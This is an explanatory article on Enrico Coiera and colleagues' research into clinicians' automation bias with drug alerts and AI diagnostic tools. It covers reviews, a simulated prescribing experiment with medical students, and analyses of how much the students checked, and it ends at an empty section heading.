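# Enrico Coiera on automation bias and clinicians' over-reliance on decision support

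## Automation bias and the 2017 review of when it occurs

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing the information oneself. Researchers first studied it in cockpits and control rooms. It matters in medicine because many clinicians now use clinical decision support, software that gives them advice or warnings about a particular patient, such as an alert about a dangerous drug combination. Such tools do a lot of good, and Baysari and Raban (2019), in *The safety of computerised prescribing in hospitals*, write that computerised prescribing can greatly reduce prescribing errors. The problem arises when the software is wrong and the clinician follows it.

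Enrico Coiera, a physician and computer scientist at Macquarie University in Sydney, has worked on clinicians' over-reliance on decision support for two decades. In *The Safety and Quality of Decision Support Systems*, Coiera, Westbrook and Wyatt (2006) argued that testing the software alone is not enough to judge decision support, because its effects also depend on the clinicians who use it, who may be busy or poorly resourced. His Macquarie colleague David Lyell wrote a doctoral thesis on automation bias in electronic prescribing. Together they published *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a systematic review of the wider literature on when people over-rely on automation.

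### One drug alert, four cases

Suppose a doctor is about to prescribe ibuprofen for a painful knee. Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in anyone who also takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The prescribing software compares each new order with the patient's medication list and shows an alert if it finds both drugs.

| | The software is right | The software is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | The patient takes warfarin. The doctor heeds the alert and picks another painkiller. | The patient stopped warfarin last year and nobody updated the list. A doctor who heeds the alert withholds a suitable drug: a commission error. |
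| **No alert** | The patient takes nothing that conflicts with ibuprofen. The doctor prescribes it safely. | Another clinic started the patient on warfarin. Its letter is in the file, but nobody added the drug to the list. A doctor who takes silence for clearance prescribes ibuprofen: an omission error. |

A commission error is acting on advice that is wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In both cases the doctor could have avoided the error through what researchers call verification, which means checking the advice, or the absence of a warning, against another source. Asking the patient or glancing at the letter would have been enough. If no such source existed, the software would have misled the doctor, but it would be odd to call the result a bias.

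Over-reliance on decision support can be observed only when the software is wrong, because when it is right, a doctor who never checks its advice will write the same prescription as one who always does. Researchers therefore have to introduce errors deliberately or wait for them to occur.

*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes a mix-up between Dilantin, a seizure drug, and diltiazem, a heart drug. A member of the pharmacy staff accepted diltiazem as the correct entry in the pharmacy's ordering system. A nurse later noticed that the display on the dispensing cabinet disagreed with a handwritten entry on the medication record, but wrongly trusted the display.

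### Complacency and alert fatigue

Automation complacency occurs when someone stops watching a system closely because it has usually worked well. Automation bias affects the decision itself. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians with automation bias accept a system's guidance and stop looking for evidence to confirm it, and perhaps also hand over responsibility for the decision. The effect is reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal. According to the same article, complacency makes people most likely to miss errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when their shift is nearly over.

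The two are hard to tell apart in practice because both lead to the same prescription. A doctor who misses the warfarin letter may have stopped paying attention, or may have thought about it and decided that the software would have shown a warning.

Alert fatigue has the opposite effect to automation bias. Clinicians who see too many irrelevant warnings begin to dismiss them all, including the correct ones. A doctor may, for example, dismiss a correct alert that a patient takes warfarin. Hospitals usually respond by showing fewer alerts, but this creates more opportunities for automation bias, because an over-reliant doctor may take the absence of an alert to mean that there is no problem.

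### The multitasking view

Most of the early research came from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and much of it concerned aviation and process control. In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a simulated cockpit keeps a target centred by hand and manages the fuel while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges. At some point the system fails to detect a fault, and volunteers who are busy with the manual tasks tend to miss it too.

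The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. They argued that automation bias, which earlier writers had treated as a special case of flawed decision-making, also depends on attentional processes like those behind complacency, and that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena.

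The link between multitasking and automation bias is therefore less direct than the link between multitasking and complacency. Lyell and Coiera describe the prevailing human factors view in stronger terms, as holding that automation bias occurs *only* in multitasking environments, and they set out to test that claim. The claim matters for medicine because a radiologist reading one scan in a quiet room, or a doctor working through one diagnosis, is not multitasking. If it were right, these clinicians would be at little risk from faulty advice.

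Medical evidence already gave some reason for doubt. In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed studies of automation bias, focusing on health care. They listed workload, task complexity and time pressure among the things that make it worse, so multitasking was at most one strain among several. PSQH cites their review for the figure that clinicians overrode their own correct decisions in favour of erroneous advice between 6% and 11% of the time. The group's most often quoted pooled estimate, which PSQH credits to a 2014 paper by the same three, is that wrong output raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. That increase is relative, so if 20 in every 100 unaided decisions were wrong, about 25 would be wrong with erroneous advice. We can't tell from either figure what the clinicians were doing at the time, or how hard it would have been for them to find the mistake.

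### How Lyell and Coiera built the review

Lyell and Coiera searched nine databases covering medicine, psychology, engineering and business for papers from 1983 to 2015. They identified 890 papers and kept 40. Only 6 of those came from health care, so any lesson for doctors rests largely on studies of people who were not treating patients.

To qualify for the review, a study had to evaluate people doing a task with the help of automation, and the assisted work had to have resulted in errors. Participants also had to be able to verify that the automation was correct and to perform the task manually. These last two requirements limit the review to errors that participants had the means to avoid. A pilot with only one instrument cannot check it, so following it is the best option available, and someone who could not do the task without the machine has no judgement of their own to abandon.

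The authors then grouped the tasks, noted the type of task and automation, and recorded whether participants were multitasking. They also rated each task for what they call verification complexity, which is how hard it is to check that the automation is right.

The idea behind the rating comes from cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed from the 1980s onwards. Cognitive load is the mental effort a person is spending on a task. Working memory holds only a few things at once, and in Sweller's theory the load depends on how many elements a person has to process together. A list of twenty foreign words can be difficult to learn because of its length, but it isn't complex in this sense, since each word can be learned without the others and the load at any moment is light. A short equation may impose a much heavier load, because changing one term changes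 what has to happen to the rest.

Verification complexity applies that thinking to the act of checking. An automatic monitor that reports normal pressure in a pipe is easy to verify if there is a gauge beside it with a green band, because the operator only has to see whether the needle is inside the band. It is harder to verify a diagnosis suggested by software that reads an electrocardiogram, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. A doctor has to compare the shapes and intervals across several leads, set them against the patient's symptoms and perhaps an older tracing, and hold all of this in mind until a pattern emerges. The doctor has in effect made the diagnosis again, so checking takes about as much work as the software was supposed to save.

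The rating measures how hard an answer is to check, which can be easy even when the task is hard. Finding a hairline fracture on an X-ray may take a trained eye some time, but confirming one that software has circled can be quick. If the software has marked nothing, confirming that there is no fracture means searching the whole image. This difference may be partly why the bias is reportedly strongest when a machine calls a case normal.

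### What they found, and how much it supports

Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks, contrary to the prevailing view. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and were complex to verify. They concluded that automation bias appears to be associated with how much cognitive load people experience in decision tasks, and not uniquely with multitasking. They suggested that efforts to minimise the bias might focus on reducing cognitive load.

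Lyell and Coiera's account does not contradict the cockpit experiments. Flying by hand while managing fuel can use up a person's mental capacity, as can working through a difficult electrocardiogram. In their view, earlier researchers had found a real effect but defined one of its causes too narrowly.

A hypothetical example shows why the difficulty of checking should matter so much. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100. If each check takes five seconds, a user who checks everything spends about 100 seconds for every error found. If each check takes five minutes, finding an error takes 100 minutes, and few people with a full clinic will spend that long. If accuracy then rises to 99 in 100, the time per error increases fivefold, to more than eight hours. As software improves, each check seems less worthwhile, so users become less likely to look for the rare errors that remain.

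The review's two conclusions need different amounts of evidence. A few sound counterexamples are enough to disprove the claim that automation bias occurs only in multitasking. Showing that people over-rely more as checking gets harder requires comparing otherwise similar studies, which the review could not do. Its diagnosis and monitoring studies differ in much besides verification complexity, including what the automation did and what counted as a mistake. The authors call the literature fragmented and report large discrepancies in how studies measured and described automation bias.

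Even the counterexamples are weaker than they look, because few of the studies reported the statistical significance of automation bias against a control condition. Some doctors who prescribe ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin after the software gives no warning would have missed the interaction with no software at all. Only a comparison with unaided doctors shows how many of the errors the missing warning caused. This comparison matters most in diagnosis, since people get hard diagnoses wrong on their own.

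Another difficulty is that the review selected studies in which assisted work had resulted in errors. It can therefore show where automation bias occurs but not how often, and it is poorly suited to finding tasks that people handled well. If a study found that nobody was misled on a task that was very hard to check, it would be strong evidence against the cognitive load account, but it would not have met the review's inclusion criteria.

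Rating the complexity of a task also does not measure the cognitive load on the person doing it. A cardiologist recognises at a glance a tracing that a student has to work out piece by piece. Cognitive load theory predicts this, since knowledge lets people treat many elements as one. The same task can therefore have a high verification complexity for one participant and a low one for another. The cognitive load account may still be right, and it is a more plausible explanation for over-reliance in a quiet room than the view it replaced. But in 2017 it was a hypothesis based on a pattern across dissimilar studies. Testing it requires an experiment that varies the complexity and keeps everything else constant. Lyell, Coiera and colleagues attempted this in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, and later measured the load itself.

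### The 2025 review of human–AI collaboration

Lyell and Coiera's search ended in 2015, before the present generation of AI. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total.

They accept the 2017 review's main points, that automation bias also occurs in single tasks and that cognitive load explains it better than multitasking does, but they restate them with more confidence. In their summary, the harder it is to verify the automation, the more likely people are to trust it unduly. Lyell and Coiera had written only that the bias "appears to be associated" with load. The 2017 data did not establish a rule, though readers who meet the idea through later reviews could easily think they did.

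Romeo and Conti mostly add findings about the user and about explanations. They still list verification demands as a contributing factor, along with professional expertise, AI literacy (how well a person understands what such systems can and cannot do) and the way trust develops over time. They also looked at explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their output. They found that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but are often insufficient to improve the accuracy of decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple may even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals with low AI literacy. This fits the cognitive load account reasonably well, since a technical explanation gives users more to process and an overly simple one doesn't help them check the advice.

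Their review has limitations of its own. They excluded conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their work on how people use AI. They supplemented their database searches with papers from reference lists and their personal files. They also treated automation bias and complacency as interchangeable "for simplicity", so the review cannot show whether multitasking contributes more to one than the other.

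Lyell and Coiera want to lower cognitive load. Romeo and Conti want designs that push people to engage and check for themselves, citing evidence that greater verification effort reduces complacency towards wrong AI recommendations. The two reviews can both be right if the effort of finding evidence is separated from the effort of thinking about it. Putting the warfarin letter next to the alert spares the doctor a search but still leaves them to make the judgement, whereas software that supplies a finished answer spares them both.

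Recent work with AI suggests that the second kind of saving is risky. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through challenging eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt less burdened and more confident, even when they had changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. Overall, their confidence matched their accuracy less closely, and in about a third of cases it rose without justification. Lower load alone is therefore a poor sign that automation bias has decreased, since clinicians may feel less burdened because they have stopped checking.

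## What wrong alerts did to prescribing in a controlled experiment

Few of the studies in the 2017 review could show how many errors people would have made without the software. Lyell, Coiera and five colleagues measured this in the experiment they reported the same year in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Nobody had tested for automation bias in this setting before, although drug alerts are among the most common kinds of decision support.

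### How the experiment worked

The participants were 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees at Australian universities. Each used a simulated prescribing system to work through nine scenarios. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, much like the list a junior doctor works from when admitting someone to hospital. One medicine on each list was wrong for that patient, for example because of its dose or an interaction with another drug. A clinical pharmacist rated this error as potentially lethal in one scenario, serious in five and significant in three. The researchers chose other medicines that clearly had nothing wrong with them.

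Each student had correct decision support in three scenarios, where the only alert was for the dangerous medicine. In another three, the support was incorrect because the software gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and showed a false alert for a safe one. The remaining three were the control condition, in which the alerts were switched off and the students knew it.

The researchers also varied the scenarios. Low-complexity scenarios contained six pieces of information, such as symptoms, allergies and test results, and three of the six were the medicines to prescribe. High-complexity scenarios contained seventeen, including eight medicines. Some low-complexity scenarios included an interruption, when the student had to find three facts, remember them and calculate a dose before going on. Every student completed one scenario for each combination of support and complexity, and the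 researchers randomly assigned scenarios to the types of support.

A student who saw an alert could drop the medicine, or override the alert and give a reason. The system also linked to the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard reference that students could use to find errors and check alerts. The researchers told students that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", that they should always double-check, and that they should trust the handbook if the two disagreed. This briefing overstated the software's accuracy, since the decision support was wrong in half of the scenarios that had it.

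### The error rates

| | Real errors missed (omission errors) | Safe medicines withheld (commission errors) |
|---|---|---|
| **No support** | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| **Correct support** | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| **Incorrect support** | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Without the software, the students missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions. With correct alerts, they missed one in twelve. When the software failed to flag the error, they missed more than three quarters, so they did worse than with no software. False alerts had an even larger effect. Students withheld a safe medicine in nearly two thirds of the scenarios with a false alert, but rarely did so otherwise.

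The paper's figures of "28.7% more" missed errors and "56.9% more" withheld medicines are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, incorrect support raised missed errors by 58% and made students almost nine times as likely to withhold a safe medicine. The abstract is easy to misread for the same reason, because the 65.8% it gives for commission errors in low-complexity scenarios is the difference from the control condition. The actual rate was 69.2%.

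Two other figures in the paper really are relative changes. Correct support reduced the total number of prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support increased it by 86.6%. These totals include errors unrelated to the alerts, mostly mistakes in copying out the prescription. The increase is somewhat inflated because the analysis covered 356 scenarios with incorrect support but only 324 without support.

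The differences between incorrect support and no support are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers compared each student's results with incorrect support and with no support, at each level of complexity. Because they were testing five hypotheses, they required a p-value below 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05. Five of the six comparisons had p-values below 0.0001. The sixth, for missed errors in interrupted scenarios, narrowly met the threshold at 0.009.

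Students also overrode correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8.3% of scenarios with correct support. They often explained that the patient needed the drug for a particular condition or already took it regularly ("patient usual dose"). Lyell, Coiera and colleagues conclude that participants had trouble telling when the software was wrong, and that some also had trouble telling when it was right.

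The experiment can't separate the effect of a missing alert from that of a false one, because incorrect support always combined the two. A student who missed the dangerous medicine had usually just dealt with a warning about something else. That warning may have distracted the student, or suggested that the software had checked the list and found its only problem. Software that gave no alert at all might have misled fewer people.

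### Interruptions

Interruptions had no detectable effect. With incorrect decision support, interrupted students missed almost the same percentage of errors as uninterrupted ones (79.3% against 79.2%). They withheld fewer safe medicines (59.5% against 69.2%), but this difference was not statistically significant. Without decision support, interrupted students missed 8.9 percentage points more errors than uninterrupted ones, which was not significant either. Task complexity also had no detectable effect on automation bias, contrary to what the researchers expected.

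This is weak evidence that interruptions are harmless on a ward. The researchers sized the study to detect differences of at least 25 percentage points between incorrect support and no support, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. They also point out that the screen still showed partly completed orders when students returned, and that nobody was in a hurry. The interruption appeared only while a student was looking at drug information, and the analysis left out 62 scenarios in which it never appeared, which probably removed some of the students who checked least.

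### How often can the software be wrong?

We can use the error rates to estimate how unreliable the alerts would have to be before students were better off without them. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that students rely on the software to the same extent however often it fails.

Over 100 scenarios, correct support prevents about 41 missed errors (49.1 minus 8.3) and incorrect support adds about 29 (77.8 minus 49.1). If *p* is the share of scenarios in which the support is wrong, the harm equals the benefit when:

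28.7 × *p* = 40.8 × (1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 0.59, so the support would have to be wrong in about 59% of scenarios before it caused more missed errors than no support. For withheld medicines, the break-even point is only about 4%, because correct support prevents about 2 cases per 100 scenarios while incorrect support adds about 57. The true break-even point may be even lower, because the small benefit was not statistically significant. If correct support does nothing to stop doctors withholding safe medicines, any false alerts would lead them to withhold more.

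These results do not mean that a hospital should switch off alerts that are wrong 5% of the time. A missed error in this experiment could have killed a patient, whereas going without a safe medicine will often do less harm. But every scenario contained a dangerous prescription, while most orders in ordinary practice are fine. Correct alerts therefore have fewer errors to prevent in practice, and false alerts have more chances to do harm.

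Reliance is also unlikely to stay constant. Lyell, Coiera and colleagues note that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. Greater bias would not change the first result much. Even if students missed every error the software failed to flag, the break-even point for missed errors would fall only from 59% to about 44%.

Software that is often wrong leads to alert fatigue instead. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that incorrect advice usually lowered diagnostic performance but also lowered users' trust in the system. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report in *From model failure to system harm* (2026) that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. A system that was wrong 59% of the time would probably lose most of its benefit this way.

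### Would qualified clinicians do better?

The participants were on average 24 years old, and only 5.8% had any training in electronic prescribing systems. No patient could come to harm, and the reward for taking part was two movie vouchers and a certificate. The paper acknowledges that the results may not apply to experienced prescribers and that the true rate of automation bias in hospitals could differ. An experienced doctor would recognise some of the dangerous prescriptions without an alert.

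Qualified doctors, however, follow wrong advice about medicines. In an earlier experiment by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, general practitioners chose drugs for clinical scenarios and then received computer advice. Wrong advice led a significant number to change a correct answer to an incorrect one. Several randomised studies of diagnosis by qualified clinicians provide further evidence.

The largest of these dates from 2023 and tested an earlier generation of AI. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who worked in 13 US states according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The participants judged real cases of acute respiratory failure, deciding whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.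 According to The Hospitalist, the first two of the nine cases came without AI to establish a baseline, the next six with AI predictions and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model. Others came from models the researchers deliberately trained to be biased, for example to rate pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation: a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the prediction.

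Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that unaided accuracy was about 73%. The accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. A heatmap could reveal the fault by highlighting something irrelevant, such as low bone density in an elderly patient, but this gave clinicians no significant protection. Healthcare Dive reports that explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, too little to rule out chance. The earlier break-even calculation, applied here, suggests that without explanations, biased predictions in about one case in five would cancel the accurate model's benefit.

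*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or conventional resources as they wished. One group received the recommendations unchanged. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for the other group. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

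Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is an average over all six cases, so if the flawed-advice group lost nothing in the three cases where its advice was sound, it lost about 28 points in the other three. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

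But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much worse physicians did with flawed recommendations than they would have done unaided. Some of the difference between the groups may be the benefit of good advice, which the second group did not get in half of its cases. A physician who ignored the flawed recommendations and reached the same wrong answer alone would also have lowered that group's score. The trial does show that the training did not make physicians immune to bad advice.

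In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen Spanish family physicians carry out 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions every time, but the physicians saw them in only some of the consultations. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. The difference is 17 percentage points, so on these numbers, counting every agreement with a wrong suggestion as automation bias would have exaggerated the effect about threefold.

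The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, and 13 physicians are too few to settle whether it was real. The assistant improved overall performance: physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. The unassisted physicians could not look anything up, which probably made the AI seem more useful than it would be in a normal clinic. At least one author was also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

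Expertise seems to help people resist wrong advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found that incorrect AI feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, radiologists and other physicians read chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. All groups were susceptible, but the radiologists were less so. The Australian students' error rates therefore probably overstate those of experienced prescribers, though there is little reason to think that experience removes the problem.

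The chest X-ray study also gives a reason to doubt the name "automation bias". The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a fellow radiologist, and wrong advice misled both groups. These experiments may partly measure a general readiness to accept advice. The prescribing experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the effect was specific to automation.

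In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) considers the evidence that relying on AI harms performance to be too limited to show how large the effects are or how long they last, because it comes from isolated or weakly designed studies. That is a fair description of most of this work, although the 457-clinician trial is not among the review's nine main studies.

Evidence from real clinics is still scarce. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 encounters. Of these, 67 appeared in the final notes. Nobody knows how many of the same mistakes the clinicians would have made without the model. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events attributed to the AI. But harmful recommendations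 had reached the notes in fewer than 5% of encounters in the earlier study, so an average across all patients could easily hide some harm.

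## Checking, mental effort and task complexity

The error rates in the prescribing experiment show that faulty decision support misled the students, but not how. Some may never have checked the relevant medicine, and others may have checked it and still missed the problem. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera reanalysed the data twice to find out. *The effect of cognitive load and task complexity on automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2018) examined how much mental effort the students were spending, and *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) examined what they had looked up.

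### What the students looked up

The prescribing system logged which entries in the Australian Medicines Handbook each student opened, and for how long. The researchers measured verification by whether the student opened the entry for the medicine in question and by the share of the task time spent viewing any entries. They excluded the interrupted scenarios because the interruptions came while students were checking. This left six scenarios per student, so the error rates differ slightly from those in the first paper.

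| | Opened the entry for the dangerous medicine | Missed the error after opening it | Missed the error without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No support** | 113 of 240 scenarios (47%) | 35% | 57% |
| **Correct support** | 106 of 240 (44%) | 8% | 9% |
| **Incorrect support** | 37 of 240 (15%) | 46% | 83% |

With incorrect support, students opened the relevant entry about a third as often as with no software. False alerts produced a similar pattern of errors. Students withheld the safe medicine in 46% of scenarios where they had opened its entry and 83% where they had not.

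Students were more likely to check a medicine when the software flagged it. They opened the entry for a flagged medicine about half the time, whether the alert was correct (44%) or false (49%). When the software flagged something else, they opened the entry for the dangerous medicine only 15% of the time. This may be partly because each alert linked directly to the medicine's entry. Checking only the alerts does not protect a doctor against omission errors.

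The share of time students spent on handbook entries also fell, from an estimated 34% without decision support to 26.6% with incorrect support and 18.2% with correct support. Students did not know which kind of support they had, but they probably spent less time checking correct alerts because the handbook entry contains the same warning, which makes the alert quick to confirm. After a false alert, a student has to keep reading in search of a problem that isn't there.

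These shares come from a statistical model of 366 scenarios, about half of the total. It includes only those in which a student opened at least one entry and the system recorded usable times. In about a third of all scenarios, students opened nothing, although the researchers had told them to always double-check. Eleven students never opened an entry. Still, differences between students accounted for only 23% of the variation in viewing time, so a split between careful and careless people doesn't fully explain the results.

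Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced verification caused errors. The software almost certainly caused the drop in look-ups, because every student worked both with and without it, on scenarios assigned at random. It is less certain that fewer look-ups caused the errors, because students chose which entries to open. A student who already suspected a medicine was more likely to look it up and to reject it, so some of the difference in errors between students who looked and those who didn't reflects what they already knew.

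Fewer look-ups probably can't explain all of the harm either. With incorrect support, students opened the relevant entry in 76 fewer scenarios than without support, and missed 72 more errors. Even if they missed the error in all 76 scenarios, they would have missed about 27 of them anyway at the 35% rate in the table, so the lost look-ups would account for about 49 of the extra 72. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the students who stopped looking were typical of those who looked. If it is roughly right, incorrect support also affected students who would not have opened the handbook anyway. These students often recognised the error from memory when they had no software, but did so less often when the software gave no warning.

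### Looking but not seeing

When the decision support was incorrect, students who opened the right entry still prescribed the dangerous medicine 46% of the time. A pharmacist and one of the researchers had checked beforehand that the entries contained clear and sufficient information to identify each error.

Earlier researchers had found the same thing in aviation and process control, and called it "looking but not seeing". People have the information in front of them but fail to take it in because their attention is elsewhere. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues suggested that automation bias itself leads people to think less about what they are reading. A doctor might open the entry for ibuprofen and skim past the line about warfarin because the software has already made the order seem fine.

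The prescribing data only weakly support this explanation. Without decision support, students also missed 35% of errors after opening the entry, so automation bias can't have caused most of these failures. At that rate, students would have missed about 13 errors in the 37 scenarios with incorrect support. They missed 17, and a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

The log also can't show what students read. It recorded that an entry was on the screen, but a student who opened it to find the usual dose may never have reached the section on interactions. Viewing time gives slightly more evidence. Students who missed errors spent an estimated 24.7% of their time on the handbook, against 28.4% for those who did not. With incorrect support, students who withheld the safe medicine spent 23.6%, against 29.7% for those who did not. Lyell and colleagues conclude that a quick look protects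 less than a careful one. However, these times cover all the entries a student viewed, including those for medicines that had nothing wrong with them.

### Too much effort or too little?

The 2017 review proposed that people over-rely on automation when their cognitive load is high. The 2018 analysis tested this and found that high-complexity scenarios raised the students' cognitive load, but students who missed errors had a significantly lower load than those who caught them. There was no difference for commission errors.

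Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera take this as a sign that students missed errors because they put too little effort into the task. They connect it with the "cognitive miser" theory from social psychology, which holds that people prefer quick, adequate ways of thinking to slower, more accurate ones. On this view, doctors may rely on an alert system simply because it makes the job easier, even when they aren't overwhelmed.

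This would also explain why commission errors did not follow the same pattern. When an alert is missing, the student can carry on to the next medicine. A false alert interrupts the order until the student responds, so everyone who sees one has to do some thinking, whatever they decide. The researchers call the absence of a difference curious and do not offer this explanation.

Low cognitive load may, however, be a result of missing an error rather than the cause. A student who notices that a medicine looks dangerous has to read the entry, compare it with the patient's history and decide whether to leave the drug out, which is extra work that a student who notices nothing doesn't do. The two groups would then differ in cognitive load even if they had been equally willing to check at the start.

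The low-load finding is also weaker evidence against the review's hypothesis than it seems, because people can put little effort into a task that demands a lot. A doctor who faces a difficult case at the end of a long shift may leave the checking to the software because the case demands too much. The doctor's load then falls, and researchers who measured it at that point would find a low load in someone who had come to rely on the software because of overload.

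The other half of the result is that scenarios that raised the load did not produce more automation bias. This is harder to reconcile with the overload account, in which high load makes people rely on automation.

### Why harder scenarios did not produce more errors

With incorrect support, students missed 79.2% of errors in low-complexity scenarios and 75.0% in high-complexity ones. After a false alert, they withheld the safe medicine in 69.2% of low-complexity scenarios and 64.2% of high-complexity ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both were in the opposite direction to the hypothesis. Compared with the results without support, the effect of false alerts also appears smaller in high-complexity scenarios, because students without support withheld the comparison medicine more often in those scenarios (12.5% against 3.3%).

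Yet the harder scenarios appeared to reduce verification. The share of time students spent on the handbook fell from 33.6% to 19.5%. Lyell and colleagues call it puzzling that less checking did not lead to more errors.

Measuring viewing time as a share of scenario time may explain part of the puzzle. The median scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds at low complexity and 5 minutes 25 seconds at high complexity, so the shares come to about 55 and 63 seconds of reading. This estimate is rough because the shares exclude scenarios in which students opened nothing, but it suggests that students read for about a minute in both cases. High-complexity scenarios had eight medicines to cover instead of three, so the reading time per medicine fell from about 18 seconds to 8. Entering the extra prescriptions took up most of the additional time.

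Catching the error depended on looking up the one dangerous medicine, and task complexity made little difference to how often students did this. When the decision support was incorrect, they opened the medicine's entry in 17.5% of low-complexity scenarios and 13.3% of high-complexity ones, a difference that was not significant. Complexity may have had little room to reduce checking, because so few students checked the right medicine even in the easier scenarios.

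One of the researchers' two explanations, given in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, is that the two levels of complexity may have differed too little. Students without decision support missed 45.8% of errors at low complexity and 48.3% at high complexity, so even the simple scenarios were difficult, and the complex ones were barely harder. The 2018 finding complicates this explanation, because the extra material in the complex scenarios was enough to raise cognitive load, even though it didn't make the errors noticeably harder to find.

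In the 2019 paper they suggest instead that both levels of complexity were above a threshold that triggers automation bias. This is possible, but testing it would require a much easier scenario than the experiment included, such as one with a single medicine and a single allergy. Complexity above the threshold would also have to have no further effect, since students still caught more than a fifth of the errors and could have done worse.

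A simpler possibility is that the experiment varied the number of items in a scenario rather than verification complexity. More items do create more possible problems. If every medicine could clash with every other item, a low-complexity scenario has 12 possible clashes and a high-complexity one has 100. But students could look up each medicine separately, and each scenario contained one real error, which they could find by opening one entry and matching it to something about the patient. High-complexity scenarios required more checks, and more facts to compare with each entry, but the check that revealed the error was of much the same kind.

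Other experiments have varied the difficulty of each check more directly. The 2017 paper contrasts its results with those of Bailey and Scerbo, who asked people to monitor a system for dangerous readings. The simple version showed gauges with the critical regions marked, while the complex version showed raw numbers and required participants to remember the critical values for four types of reading. Performance worsened as complexity increased. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, volunteers categorising shapes were more likely to seek help from automation when the task was difficult, and were more influenced by it. These results favour the review's hypothesis, although neither task is much like prescribing.

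The closest medical comparison is the general practitioner study by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, in which a panel of practitioners rated the difficulty of the scenarios. Doctors working without advice were significantly less accurate in difficult scenarios than in medium ones, but difficulty had no effect on commission errors. This does not refute the hypothesis that people over-rely on advice more when it is harder to check, because the difficulty of a decision is not quite the same as the difficulty of checking advice about it.

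A better test would keep the number of medicines constant and vary only how hard the prescription is to check. In one version, the handbook might name the patient's condition as a reason to avoid the drug. In the other, it might give a limit for kidney function, and the student would have to calculate the patient's kidney function from a blood test. If verification complexity drives automation bias, missing alerts should add more errors in the second version than in the first, compared with students working without software on the same version.

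### Pharmacists and an eye tracker

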